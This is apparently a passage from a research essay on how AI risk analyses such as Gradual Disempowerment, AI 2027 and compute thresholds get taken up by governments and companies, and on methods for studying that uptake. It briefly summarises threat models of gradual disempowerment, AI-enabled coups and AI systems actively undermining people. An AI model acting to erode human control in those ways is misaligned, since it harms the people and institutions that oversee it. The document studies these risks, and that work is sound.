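Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no single decision is obviously wrong and no AI disobeys anyone. Each change also makes the others harder to resist. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from its voters and more reason to allow further automation.

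The clearest uptake is at Anthropic, whose researchers published a study in January 2026 of "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against their own values. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate such conversations more favorably than others. Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, were also co-authors of this study.

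This is conceptual use, because a developer took up the idea as something worth measuring. But the idea changed considerably, since the original argument is about whole societies and the study measured only the part of the problem that a company can see in its own records. A person could finish every conversation with Claude well informed and still lose their job and political influence.

It is unclear whether any government has acted on the paper. One co-author worked at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, so officials had an easy way to hear about it. But they could also have found the idea in the first full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team finished before the paper came out. That report distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions. An official who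 worries about passive loss of control in 2026 may therefore not have got the idea from Kulveit and colleagues.

Attribution is just as difficult inside companies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, warns that seizures of power have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove this check. This is close to what *Gradual Disempowerment* says about states and soldiers, and even closer to an April 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues.

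Kingdon's theory would have predicted little official use of the paper. The paper suggests responses, such as tracking how much influence people still have and limiting AI's influence over institutions, but any ministry would need years to turn these into legal text. There was also no focusing event, and a gradual process may never produce one. The theory of boundary organizations also predicts little use, because existing intermediaries mostly test models and this risk does not arise from any single model.

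Studies of contact between researchers and users would have explained this case better. Duvenaud had worked on alignment research at Anthropic, where the paper was most clearly used, before it came out. The best rival explanation is that the company was already studying how its models flatter and influence users, and might have run much the same study without the paper, under a different title. The authors' participation shows how the concept got into the company's research, but not that the concept changed what Anthropic measured.

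### Predictions and outcomes

The predictions in the table concern use. "Little use" allows for a good deal of attention.

| | Compute thresholds | Capability evaluations | *AI 2027* | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and capacity | Use | Use, first by developers | Use by developers more than by officials | Use by developers |
| Kingdon | Use | Use | Attention, then fading | Little use |
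| Punctuated equilibrium | Sudden use | No clear prediction | Use, if it changes the picture of AI | Little use for now |
| Intermediaries | Use | Use | Little use | Little use |
| Advocacy coalitions | Use until power changes hands | Disputes over making tests compulsory | Each side finds support for its own view | No clear prediction |
| **Outcome** | In EU and state law; US order revoked | In company policies, government testing and some laws | Read by the vice president; effect on decisions not established | Company research; government use unclear |

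The table hardly distinguishes between the theories, although it makes them look successful. All five would have predicted at least initial use of compute thresholds, and three would have predicted the same for evaluations. These two cases therefore give no reason to favor one of those three theories over the others. The theories' predictions differ mainly for *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, the cases with the least evidence about outcomes.

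A much simpler explanation also fits all four cases: governments and companies adopt ideas when doing so requires little sacrifice. The executive order applied to no existing model, and developers wrote their own testing policies. Acting on *AI 2027* could mean slowing down the most valuable technology in the world, and acting on *Gradual Disempowerment* could mean changing how states raise money. Timing also makes the cases hard to compare. The two ideas with the most uptake came out in 2023, when leaders in Washington, London and Brussels were looking for something to do about AI. The other two came out in 2025, under an American president who had just revoked the executive order, and they have had less than half as long to take effect.

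A comparison within a single paper removes some of these difficulties. *Frontier AI Regulation* also discussed licensing, under which developers would need permission before releasing or even training a very large model. The Biden administration adopted the paper's threshold but not its licensing proposal, just as it adopted Alstott's reporting threshold but not his proposed power to hold models back. The paper's two proposals had the same authors, contacts and policy window, so contact and timing cannot explain why only one was adopted. Kingdon's requirement that a proposal be acceptable can explain it, and so can the fact that licensing would have cost the companies far more.

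Four hand-picked cases can illustrate these theories but cannot confirm any of them, especially when two of the cases are so closely connected. A different selection could have made Kingdon's theory look much worse. Researchers published many other proposals in 2023, some with clauses ready to enact, and including even one that failed for no obvious reason would have counted against his theory in the table.

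## Why do famous successes mislead about the causes of influence?

People who study influence usually start with analyses that were influential. Compute thresholds and capability evaluations left a record in drafts, testimony and company policies, and even *Gradual Disempowerment* is well known among researchers. Most analyses leave no such record. Policy documents cite less than 6 percent of research articles, and hardly anyone writes about the reports that officials never opened.

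Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes without seeing the failures. It is one form of *selection on the outcome*, in which cases enter a study because of the result the study is supposed to explain. Either the researcher or past events can do the selecting. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation whose users conquered every state that failed to adopt it. A historian who samples eighteenth-century states at random will find the innovation in all of them. She cannot tell that it determined which states survived, because there are no states without it left to compare.

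### Geddes's missing cases

In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars tried to explain why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the boom years, and the scholars concluded that repressing labor helped growth. They had plausible reasons, such as foreign investors' preference for a quiet workforce. But they had not carefully checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labor just as much.

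Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, as in India) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, or severe violence against workers, as in Syria). She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but 7 percent among developing countries generally, where growth was slightly slower if repression was heavier. Among the more advanced developing countries, it accounted for 1 percent.

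Studying East Asia had much the same effect as if specialists had picked its countries for fast growth, because incomes there grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent in Africa. A study of AI risk analyses could repeat the mistake by sampling papers whose authors later worked in government, since governments often hire people whose ideas they already like.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubted that selection explained the contrast. Keeping only high performers should normally weaken a correlation, but Geddes had found a stronger one in the fast-growing region. They also noticed that three of her seven East Asian countries seemed to be missing from her test on more advanced countries. They thought she had misread Argentina and Chile, where they believed powerful labor movements had contributed to the crises that preceded the repression.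 Correcting these problems, they suspected, would make the two results look more alike.

Geddes's other main example was Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military pressure helps set off revolutions. Skocpol did examine some countries without revolutions, such as Prussia and Japan, but not to test this part of her argument. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that, in her judgment, met Skocpol's other conditions. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Seven defeats were not followed by a revolution. Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, while Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

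Sekhon showed in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that whether these cases refute Skocpol's theory depends on what she meant. They count heavily against the claim that foreign threats always cause revolutions, or that revolutions never happen without them, but they support the claim that threats make revolution more likely. By a rough count, one of the eight defeats was followed by a revolution, a rate of about 12 percent. The nine countries' histories since independence contain roughly 60 other 20-year periods, and only two of those had a revolution, about 3 percent. The difference depends entirely on Bolivia, though, and Sekhon agreed with Geddes that Skocpol had chosen her cases badly.

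Collier and Mahoney's more basic objection was that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Anyone who adds failures to a study of AI risk analyses will face the same kind of dispute. *AI 2027* offered no policy proposals, so a critic could reasonably object to listing it as a proposal that governments rejected.

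A study's end date can also mislead. Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile stopped in 1961, after two years in which prices had risen by only 5 and 10 percent. As Geddes reads him, he expected competing groups to learn that pushing up prices and wages was futile. Inflation soon returned. Collier and Mahoney point out that Geddes's quotation leaves out a sentence in which Hirschman allowed for the opposite result, so he was more careful than she suggests. Studies of AI policy still face this danger. A study of the American executive order that ended in December 2024 would have counted its compute threshold as a rule in force, although the rule was gone by February 2025.

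### Four hundred imaginary analyses

Suppose researchers publish 400 AI risk analyses, 320 at prestigious institutions and 80 elsewhere. Governments and companies adopt 5 percent of each group.

| Institution | Adopted | Not adopted | Total | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious | 16 | 304 | 320 | 5% |
| Other | 4 | 76 | 80 | 5% |

In this example, prestigious institutions produced 80 percent of the 20 successes and 80 percent of the failures, so moving to one would not improve a researcher's chances. Someone who studies only the successes can accurately report that 80 percent of influential analyses come from prestigious institutions, and a young researcher might take that as a reason to look for a job at one.

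Prestigious institutions can account for most successes even when their analyses are less likely to be adopted. If they produced 320 analyses and 5 percent were adopted, they would have 16 successes. If other institutions produced 80 and 10 percent were adopted, they would have eight. Prestigious institutions would then account for two-thirds of all successes with half the adoption rate.

Comparing a group with the whole population is better, but it doesn't settle why the group does well. Overton describes a study, using data from 2013, which found that academics who gave evidence to British parliamentary committees came disproportionately from prestigious universities close to London. Overton suggests this was because academics got little reward for a five-hour train journey to Parliament and had to pay for it themselves. Its own similar analysis in 2020 found a much weaker bias. Prestige,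 distance or both could explain the earlier pattern, and a list of the witnesses would not show which.

### A false trade-off

Looking only at analyses that became known can also make two unrelated features seem to conflict. Suppose half of the 400 analyses are vivid and half contain a usable proposal, with every combination equally common. Each feature helps an analysis become known.

| Type of analysis | Number | Chance of becoming known | Number known |
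|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, with a proposal | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Vivid, no proposal | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Dull, with a proposal | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Dull, no proposal | 100 | 5% | 5 |

In the full set of analyses, 50 percent of the vivid ones and 50 percent of the dull ones contain a proposal. Among the known analyses, the figures are 60 percent for the vivid ones and 80 percent for the dull ones. The difference appears because a dull analysis seldom becomes known without a proposal. A reader who saw only the known analyses could easily conclude, mistakenly, that good storytellers neglect policy.

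*AI 2027* is vivid and leaves policy recommendations for later, while the papers on compute thresholds are dry and contain a number that officials could copy. Comparing only famous analyses like these can make it seem that writers must choose between vivid writing and a usable proposal. Checking whether they must would require counting the dull analyses that propose nothing, but few people could name one.

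The size of this distortion depends on how the features combine. If vividness and a proposal each quadrupled an analysis's chances, with or without the other, the rates might be 80 percent with both, 20 percent with either one alone, and 5 percent with neither. The false trade-off would then disappear. Nobody has measured which pattern better fits AI risk analyses.

The same mechanism can make a real cause look unimportant. Collier and Mahoney show this with invented data in which each extra point of a cause goes with 0.77 extra points of the outcome. When they keep only the cases that score at least 120 out of 200 on the outcome, the increase drops to 0.18. Cases with little of the cause reach 120 only if other factors raise their scores, so the cause hardly seems to matter within this group.

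A researcher in this position may start to explain each success by its own peculiarities. Collier and Mahoney suspect that this happened to Michael Porter, who studied ten successful trading nations in his 1990 book on industrial competitiveness and concluded that each faced unique issues. A historian of AI policy could easily do the same, because every adopted idea has had a well-placed supporter or lucky timing.

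### Five successes and sixty-four combinations

Small samples would mislead even if nobody selected the cases by outcome. Suppose 80 percent of all AI risk analyses share a feature that has no effect on adoption, such as having more than two authors. The chance that five successes all have it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a researcher looks at six unrelated features of this kind, the chance that all five successes share at least one is about 91 percent. She can probably think of a reason why the shared feature mattered, even though it had no effect.

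An analysis might or might not come from a prestigious institution, include a draft rule, give a number, tell a story, have a former official among its authors, and appear soon after a focusing event. These six features can combine in 64 (2⁶) ways, so even 20 well-documented cases would leave at least 44 combinations without an example. The compute threshold was a number, had a former White House official to promote it, and arrived soon after ChatGPT. To find out which of these advantages mattered, a researcher would need similar analyses that lacked one of them, and with so few known cases there may be none.

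A larger sample makes statistical tests possible, but these can mislead too. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a test of an irrelevant feature has a 5 percent chance of producing a false finding. If someone tests 20 irrelevant and independent features, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Readers can't allow for this if the researcher reports only the test that found an effect. Real features overlap, as when prestigious institutions employ more former officials. This overlap makes at least one false finding somewhat less likely, but false findings will tend to come in groups that appear to confirm one another.

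The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, that means using a significance level of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent. This makes real effects harder to detect.

Real effects are already hard to detect. A study's *power* is its chance of finding an effect that exists. If a feature doubles the chance of adoption from 5 to 10 percent, a study needs about 430 analyses with the feature and 430 without it to have 80 percent power. At the stricter level, it needs about 820 of each. If prestige doubled the adoption rate among the 400 imaginary analyses, a standard test would miss the effect more often than not.

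Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 analyses in each group, the observed adoption rates would have to be about 2 percent and 16 percent for the difference to be significant in a careful test. If the true rates are 5 and 10 percent, nearly any significant result from such a study will overstate the difference, typically by a factor of two or more.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

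Even with a complete list of failures, we could observe only one history for each analysis. Nobody can rerun 2023 to see whether the White House would choose the same threshold. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, found a way to do this for pop songs.

Researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these people to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

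The team ran the experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order with the counts beside them. In the second, the site listed the most downloaded songs first, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. The team measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

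In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group who chose independently, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. Both effects were larger when the site ranked songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another.

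In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking without telling the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity.

### How far do the songs resemble policies?

Adopting a policy is very different from downloading a song. Downloads were free, yet the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A government has to draft a rule, defend it against opponents and pay people to enforce it. Salganik and colleagues warned that their market also differed from real cultural markets, though they expected social influence to be stronger in real ones because of advertising and media attention. Their measure of quality, how much people like a song when they hear it on their own, doesn't carry over to policy either. Being liked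 is most of what makes a song good, but an AI risk analysis can persuade every reader separately and still be wrong.

Macy, Deri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on political opinions, reported in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues, including robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others.

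Much depended on who answered first. The split between the parties among the first ten people in a world predicted the later split fairly well (correlation 0.67). The split among people who answered without seeing the parties' positions was a much weaker predictor (0.18). A second version, which Macy and colleagues framed as a game, gave very similar results. In all, 4,581 people took part.

Most participants had little at stake, and the researchers had deliberately picked issues that few people had settled views on. But officials facing a new technology can be in a similar position, and they also watch one another. Legislators in California and New York who reused the 10²⁶ threshold behaved a little like participants who downloaded the song at the top of the list. If the first official document had used a different number, the states might well have copied that one.

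Policy differs from the music experiments in two ways, one that gives luck a larger role and one that gives it a smaller role. Hundreds of people chose the songs in each world, so after the first few downloads no single listener mattered much. In policy, one person can decide the outcome, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047, which adds a kind of luck the music market did not have. But governments also rule out many proposals before any copying begins. A six-month pause on training the largest models would probably have failed in nearly all of eight parallel versions of 2023. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the choice among proposals that governments would accept, where the winner may owe a good deal of its success to having appeared first.

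### Hindsight and claimed influence

Salganik and colleagues noticed that participants' tastes appeared more similar as they learned more about each other's choices, so the winners' qualities would seem predictable in retrospect. A critic who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first could have argued convincingly that its success was inevitable.

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, but gave different groups different endings. People generally rated the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did. In a further experiment, this happened even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.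 Similarly, an official interviewed today about the 2023 executive order knows which proposals got into it, and will find it hard to remember how open the choice seemed that summer.

Memory can be unreliable even without a famous outcome to distort it. As a check on their music study, Salganik and colleagues asked participants whether they knew Peter on Fire, a band that did not exist. About 14 percent said they had heard of it, and another 2 percent said they knew it pretty well.

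Those participants had nothing to gain, unlike people who write or pay for AI risk analyses. Authors know about their own meetings with officials but not their rivals', so even an honest author can overrate her part. Funders have to justify past grants, and they often learn about the results from grantees who want more funding. Surveys of researchers, such as Landry's in Canada, have the same weakness.

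Organizations also choose which successes to report. For a 2014 national review of university research, British universities submitted nearly 7,000 case studies of their impact outside academia, and the scores helped determine their public funding. Because the universities picked the cases themselves, the collection is useful for studying how research gets used, but it reveals almost nothing about how often research goes unused. Organizations' claims can also overlap. If five of them each claim responsibility for the same clause in a law, at most one can be entirely right, even if all five are sincere.

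Some organizations have reasons to understate their influence. RAND, for example, was under attack from Senator Cruz when it described its part in the executive order, while Cruz had a reason to exaggerate that part. Credit from those who used the analysis is usually better evidence, as when Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for the framework that had inspired its safety policy. But a company can also benefit from being seen to listen to outside experts.

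### What studies of successes are good for

Geddes still thought studies of successes were ideal for working out in detail how something comes about, and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. The testimony and press reports behind the executive order, for example, show how the compute threshold may have reached the White House, which a spreadsheet of 860 analyses marked "adopted" or "not adopted" would not show.

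Collier and Mahoney defend case studies of successes more strongly. They argue that when people know little about an outcome, studying one or two examples closely can be more productive than a broad comparison by someone who doesn't yet know what to measure. This seems to describe research on AI risk analyses, where it is still hard to say what should count as use. But they warn that a detailed study of one case does not remove selection bias. For example, a historian can trace every meeting that led to a law and still not know how many similar meetings produced no law.

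Successes are also the right cases for testing a claim that some condition is necessary, because a single success without that condition refutes the claim. Suppose someone says that governments never act on an AI risk analysis until an accident has hurt people on a large scale. The adoption of compute thresholds in 2023 disproves this. Failed analyses can't disprove it, because a claim about what success requires is compatible with any number of failures. For this reason Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a translation of a 1998 article, defends choosing cases by their outcome in studies of necessary conditions.

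It is harder to confirm that a condition is necessary. Suppose all five known successes had an ally inside government. If 80 percent of all analyses have such an ally, this would happen by chance about a third of the time. If only half do, it would happen about 3 percent of the time, and the pattern would deserve much more attention. So the researcher still needs a rough idea of how common allies are among the failures. Some necessary conditions are also not worth knowing, such as that the analysis be in a language someone in the government can read.

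A claim that certain advantages guarantee success can be tested by looking for failures that had all of them. SB 1047 had a detailed text, support from eminent scientists and a majority in both houses of the legislature, but it did not become law.

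## Which studies could separate the causes of uptake from luck?

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a workshop report, attributes the AI safety community's influence to structured tests and to practical proposals that policymakers could carry out. Its examples, such as the safety institutes and the summits, are successes. The explanation may be right, but testing it would also require counting the practical proposals that policymakers did not adopt.

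Several kinds of study could separate the causes of uptake from luck, but nobody seems to have published one on AI risk analyses. The closest work is Cabral and Salles-Filho's map of research in AI policy documents and the Schiffs' email experiment, but neither tests what causes uptake.

### Following every analysis from publication

A cohort study follows every member of a group, whatever happens to them. Researchers could list all the AI risk analyses published in 2027, record their features straight away, and check years later which ones governments or companies had used.

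The list needs a written rule for what to include, and it should cover essays, testimony and company reports as well as journal articles. No single database will be enough. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025), a search of a large journal index by grant number found only 17 of 74 articles from the first program of a British research unit on maternal and newborn health. *Following research into the halls of power* reports that staff at the United Nations University had similar trouble because their starting catalog had no entry for several of the university's own institutes. For AI, the dataset behind *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) could supply part of the list, but it contains only papers, so it would leave out Senate testimony such as Alstott's.

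Comparing two separate searches can show roughly how many analyses both missed. If one team finds 300 analyses, another finds 200, and 150 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of what the first found. It has probably found about half of all the analyses, so the total is around 400, and the two teams together have missed about 50. The true total is likely higher, because obscure reports are hard for both teams to find.

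Coders should record the features without knowing the outcome, ideally within weeks of publication. For older analyses, researchers could remove the authors' names and hire coders who don't follow AI policy, although removing the names would do little to disguise *AI 2027*. A language model is a risky substitute for these coders because its training data may include the outcome. Two coders should work separately so that readers can see how often they agree. The people who search for uptake shouldn't know how the coders scored each analysis, and they should spend as long on an obscure report as on a famous one.

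The team then has to wait for citations. The maternal-health study found a median of 183 weeks, about three and a half years, between an article's publication and its citation in a policy document or clinical guideline. That median covers the 134 citations that policy documents made to 43 of the unit's 110 articles, so it leaves out the 67 uncited articles and counts an article with 25 citations 25 times. It also combines two programs, with medians of 205 weeks for the one that began in 2010 and 47 weeks for its successor. The newer program's median was shorter mainly because its articles were too recent to have any late citations. Covid also shortened it, since 16 of that program's 22 citations were to Covid research.

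There is no reason to expect the health study's figure of 183 weeks to hold for AI, where the 10²⁶ threshold went from a paper to an executive order in under four months. But the delays in that study ranged from a few days to 11 years, which is a good reason not to call an analysis a failure early. *AI 2027*, for example, will not be 183 weeks old until October 2028.

A cohort study should therefore treat an analysis that hasn't yet been used as undecided. Suppose a team follows 100 analyses for four years and another 100, published later, for two. Users adopt four from each group within two years, and six more of the older ones in the next two. Dividing the 14 adoptions by 200 gives 7 percent, but that counts the unused newer analyses as failures after only two of the four years. If the newer analyses are later adopted at the same rate as the older ones were, the four-year rate is 10 percent.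 That assumption could be wrong, for instance if a change of government gives the newer analyses fewer chances to be adopted.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* found that the citation index Overton detects scholarly references in a smaller share of recent policy documents than of older ones, so newer analyses may look less used than they are.

The best precedent comes from medicine. Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, surveyed the holders of 1,347 heart and stroke research grants in Australia, Canada and Britain. They sorted those who replied by country, grant size, type of research and a rough estimate of impact, then drew cases at random from each category. This produced 29 detailed case studies, and a panel of nine rated each project's effects at least 14 years after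 it had started. A project's contribution to knowledge correlated only weakly (0.13) with its influence on policy or products.

The researchers had thought through how their findings could reach practice in all five clinical projects with high wider impact, but in only one of the four with low impact. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20, and this was one of the clearest in a longer list of findings. The team members who first looked for common factors knew which projects had succeeded. Some of the evidence came from interviews many years later, and a researcher whose work had changed medical practice might well remember planning it that way. Wooding and colleagues acknowledged that chance or unnoticed differences between projects could explain some of their results.

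A study that follows a cohort of AI risk analyses could avoid hindsight bias by coding their features before their outcomes are known. It could compare how often analyses with and without a draft rule are adopted, but it could not establish that the draft rule caused adoption, since people who write draft rules also tend to know officials. Adoptions are also so rare that a study of one year's analyses would probably detect only large effects.

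### Matched pairs

A matched comparison needs fewer analyses. Researchers pair each adopted analysis with an ignored one on a similar subject from about the same date, then look at how the two differ. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (2020) used matching to compare 39 physics papers that experts had called milestones with similar papers that they had not. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) paired papers that had attracted critical letters with others from the same journal, field and quarter of the year. Dates would matter even more for AI, because two analyses published only three months apart, in October 2022 and January 2023, would have ChatGPT's release between them. Software can help find matches. *CausalCite* (2023) describes a method that searches millions of papers for those closest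 in content to a given paper.

Only pairs that differ on a feature provide evidence about its effect. Suppose a study has 40 pairs. In 12 of them only the adopted analysis contains a draft rule, and in four only the ignored one does. The other 24 pairs don't help because both analyses have a draft rule or neither does. Chance could plausibly explain the 12-to-4 split, since 16 coin tosses give one at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

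What researchers match on also limits what they can learn. They can't measure the effect of prestige if both members of every pair come from prestigious institutions, but if they ignore prestige when choosing pairs, it may explain whatever difference they find.

Studies of open access have produced conflicting and uncertain results. One study used regression and four matching methods and concluded that making an article free to read increased its policy citations, according to the abstract on the website Digital Scholarship. The maternal-health study found no difference, but only 11 of the 76 articles from its first program were not open access, so it could easily have missed an effect. The matching study may have found an effect that doesn't exist, because well-funded teams can more easily pay open-access fees and may have other advantages that databases don't record.

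### Process tracing

Researchers can use *process tracing* to investigate whether a report caused a provision in a single case, which comparisons of many cases can't establish. They consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the report caused the provision, and how likely it would be if the report did not.

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, explains the standard tests this way. A hypothesis must pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible. For example, if the report influenced the provision, it must have existed before officials drafted it. Passing this test proves little, because many other reports existed by then too. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be hard to explain if the report had no influence, such as a drafting memo that credits it. The lack of such a memo is only weak evidence against influence, because officials don't write everything down.

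Suppose a researcher thinks, before opening the archive, that there is a 30 percent chance that the report caused the provision. If it did, she would have a 40 percent chance of finding a memo that credits it. If it did not, she would still have a 5 percent chance, since officials sometimes credit a respectable source they didn't rely on. In 1,000 cases like this, the report would be the cause in 300, and she would find a memo in 120 of those. It would not be the cause in 700, and she would find a memo in 35 of those. So if she finds the memo, the estimate rises to about 77 percent:

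(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

If she searches and finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 21 percent:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21

Finding the memo would change the researcher's estimate much more than not finding it, because she would usually fail to find one even if the report was the cause. If the government refuses to open the archive, she learns nothing about the memo and should stay at 30 percent.

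The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that officials credit only 5 percent of the reports they did not rely on. If they credit 20 percent, finding the memo raises the estimate only to about 46 percent. Counting the same evidence twice would also inflate the estimate. If an official who wrote the memo repeats its claim in an interview, treating the interview as equally strong new evidence would raise the estimate from 77 to 96 percent, although the interview adds almost nothing.

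In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) used this approach to rework one of Fairfield's studies, on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, and called the exercise the first of its kind. Evaluators have also applied the method to claims about research influence. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes an example involving research in Uganda by the International Institute for Environment and Development. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, quotes a colleague's view that case researchers had to make these judgments anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them more transparent and reliable. They are still judgments, so it would help if two people who disagreed about the report's influence wrote down their numbers before either saw the files.

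### Would someone else have proposed it?

Even with a perfect archive, counterfactual influence would be hard to establish, mainly because someone else might have proposed the same thing. Suppose our researcher concludes from the memo that there is a 77 percent chance that officials took the provision from the report. If there was an 80 percent chance that they would otherwise have got it from another source, the chance that the report changed the outcome is only about 15 percent (0.77 × 0.20).

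Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. Li, Lin and Wu automated the search in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), using more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work without the old. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples.

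Their method shows that papers replaced the same predecessor, which is weaker than showing that they said the same thing independently. For the structure of DNA, for example, they list Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling beside James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a stricter test and found mentions of an independent counterpart in 34 of 80 papers the researchers had annotated. The project set out to find such cases, so this rate does not apply to science in general.

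Nobody has a comparable count for policy proposals. Independent discovery could be more common among them, since a clause about incident reporting takes less specialized work than a theory in physics, and many people can borrow it from aviation. The published record probably understates how often it happens, because once a well-known group has proposed a threshold, someone else who was drafting the same idea may cite the group or drop the project. Researchers could look for dated drafts, grant applications and emails, and check whether each author had seen the others' work.

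It is often more realistic to ask how much sooner something happened. If another group was going to publish the same proposal two months later, the first group may have brought the rule forward by about two months. That can still matter, because a rule can change a model's release only if it takes effect before the release.

Many evaluators have stopped trying to work out how much each actor contributed to a policy change. On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* describes a shift toward measuring changes in the behavior and relationships of the people an organization dealt with directly, partly because nobody can cleanly attribute a complex policy change to one actor. Changes in behavior and relationships are easier to document, but an official can change her behavior without affecting any policy.

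Researchers can also study independent discoveries, as *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) does. It treats papers that reported the same discovery in the same year as a natural experiment, because their content is nearly identical. If two groups independently proposed the same AI rule and officials used only one version, something other than the idea would have to explain the difference, such as the authors, the format or luck. For the reverse comparison, in which the authors stay the same and the text changes, Li and colleagues assembled 3,382 papers that exist in two versions. Many AI risk analyses also appear first as preprints, so they could be compared this way, though a revised version usually gains from the attention the first one received.

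### Combinations of causes

A single feature may not be enough to get an analysis adopted. Researchers can use *qualitative comparative analysis*, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, to look for combinations that are enough. They mark each condition as present or absent in each case, group cases with the same conditions, and remove any condition that makes no difference. *The impact of research & innovation programmes*, Frontier Economics' summary of a review for Britain's public research funder, lists the method among those with high potential because evaluators often have few cases. The table shows an invented example with 24 analyses.

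| Draft rule | Ally in government | Recent focusing event | Analyses | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 6 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |

Every analysis with both a draft rule and an ally succeeded, with or without a focusing event, so the event wasn't necessary when both were present. But no analysis had an ally without a draft rule, perhaps because allies ask for drafts. A cautious researcher would conclude that the two together are sufficient. A researcher who assumes that analyses with an ally but no draft rule would also have succeeded can conclude that an ally alone is sufficient. The conclusion about draft rules therefore depends entirely on what the researcher assumes about this unobserved combination.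 Experts can make a reasoned guess about it, and the researcher should report the result under each assumption.

The method also works poorly when luck affects outcomes. If one of the four analyses in the top row had failed because a minister resigned, the researcher would have to accept the exception or add a condition to explain it. With enough conditions, almost every analysis has its own combination, and the method can account for any set of outcomes, including random ones.

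### Random briefings and natural experiments

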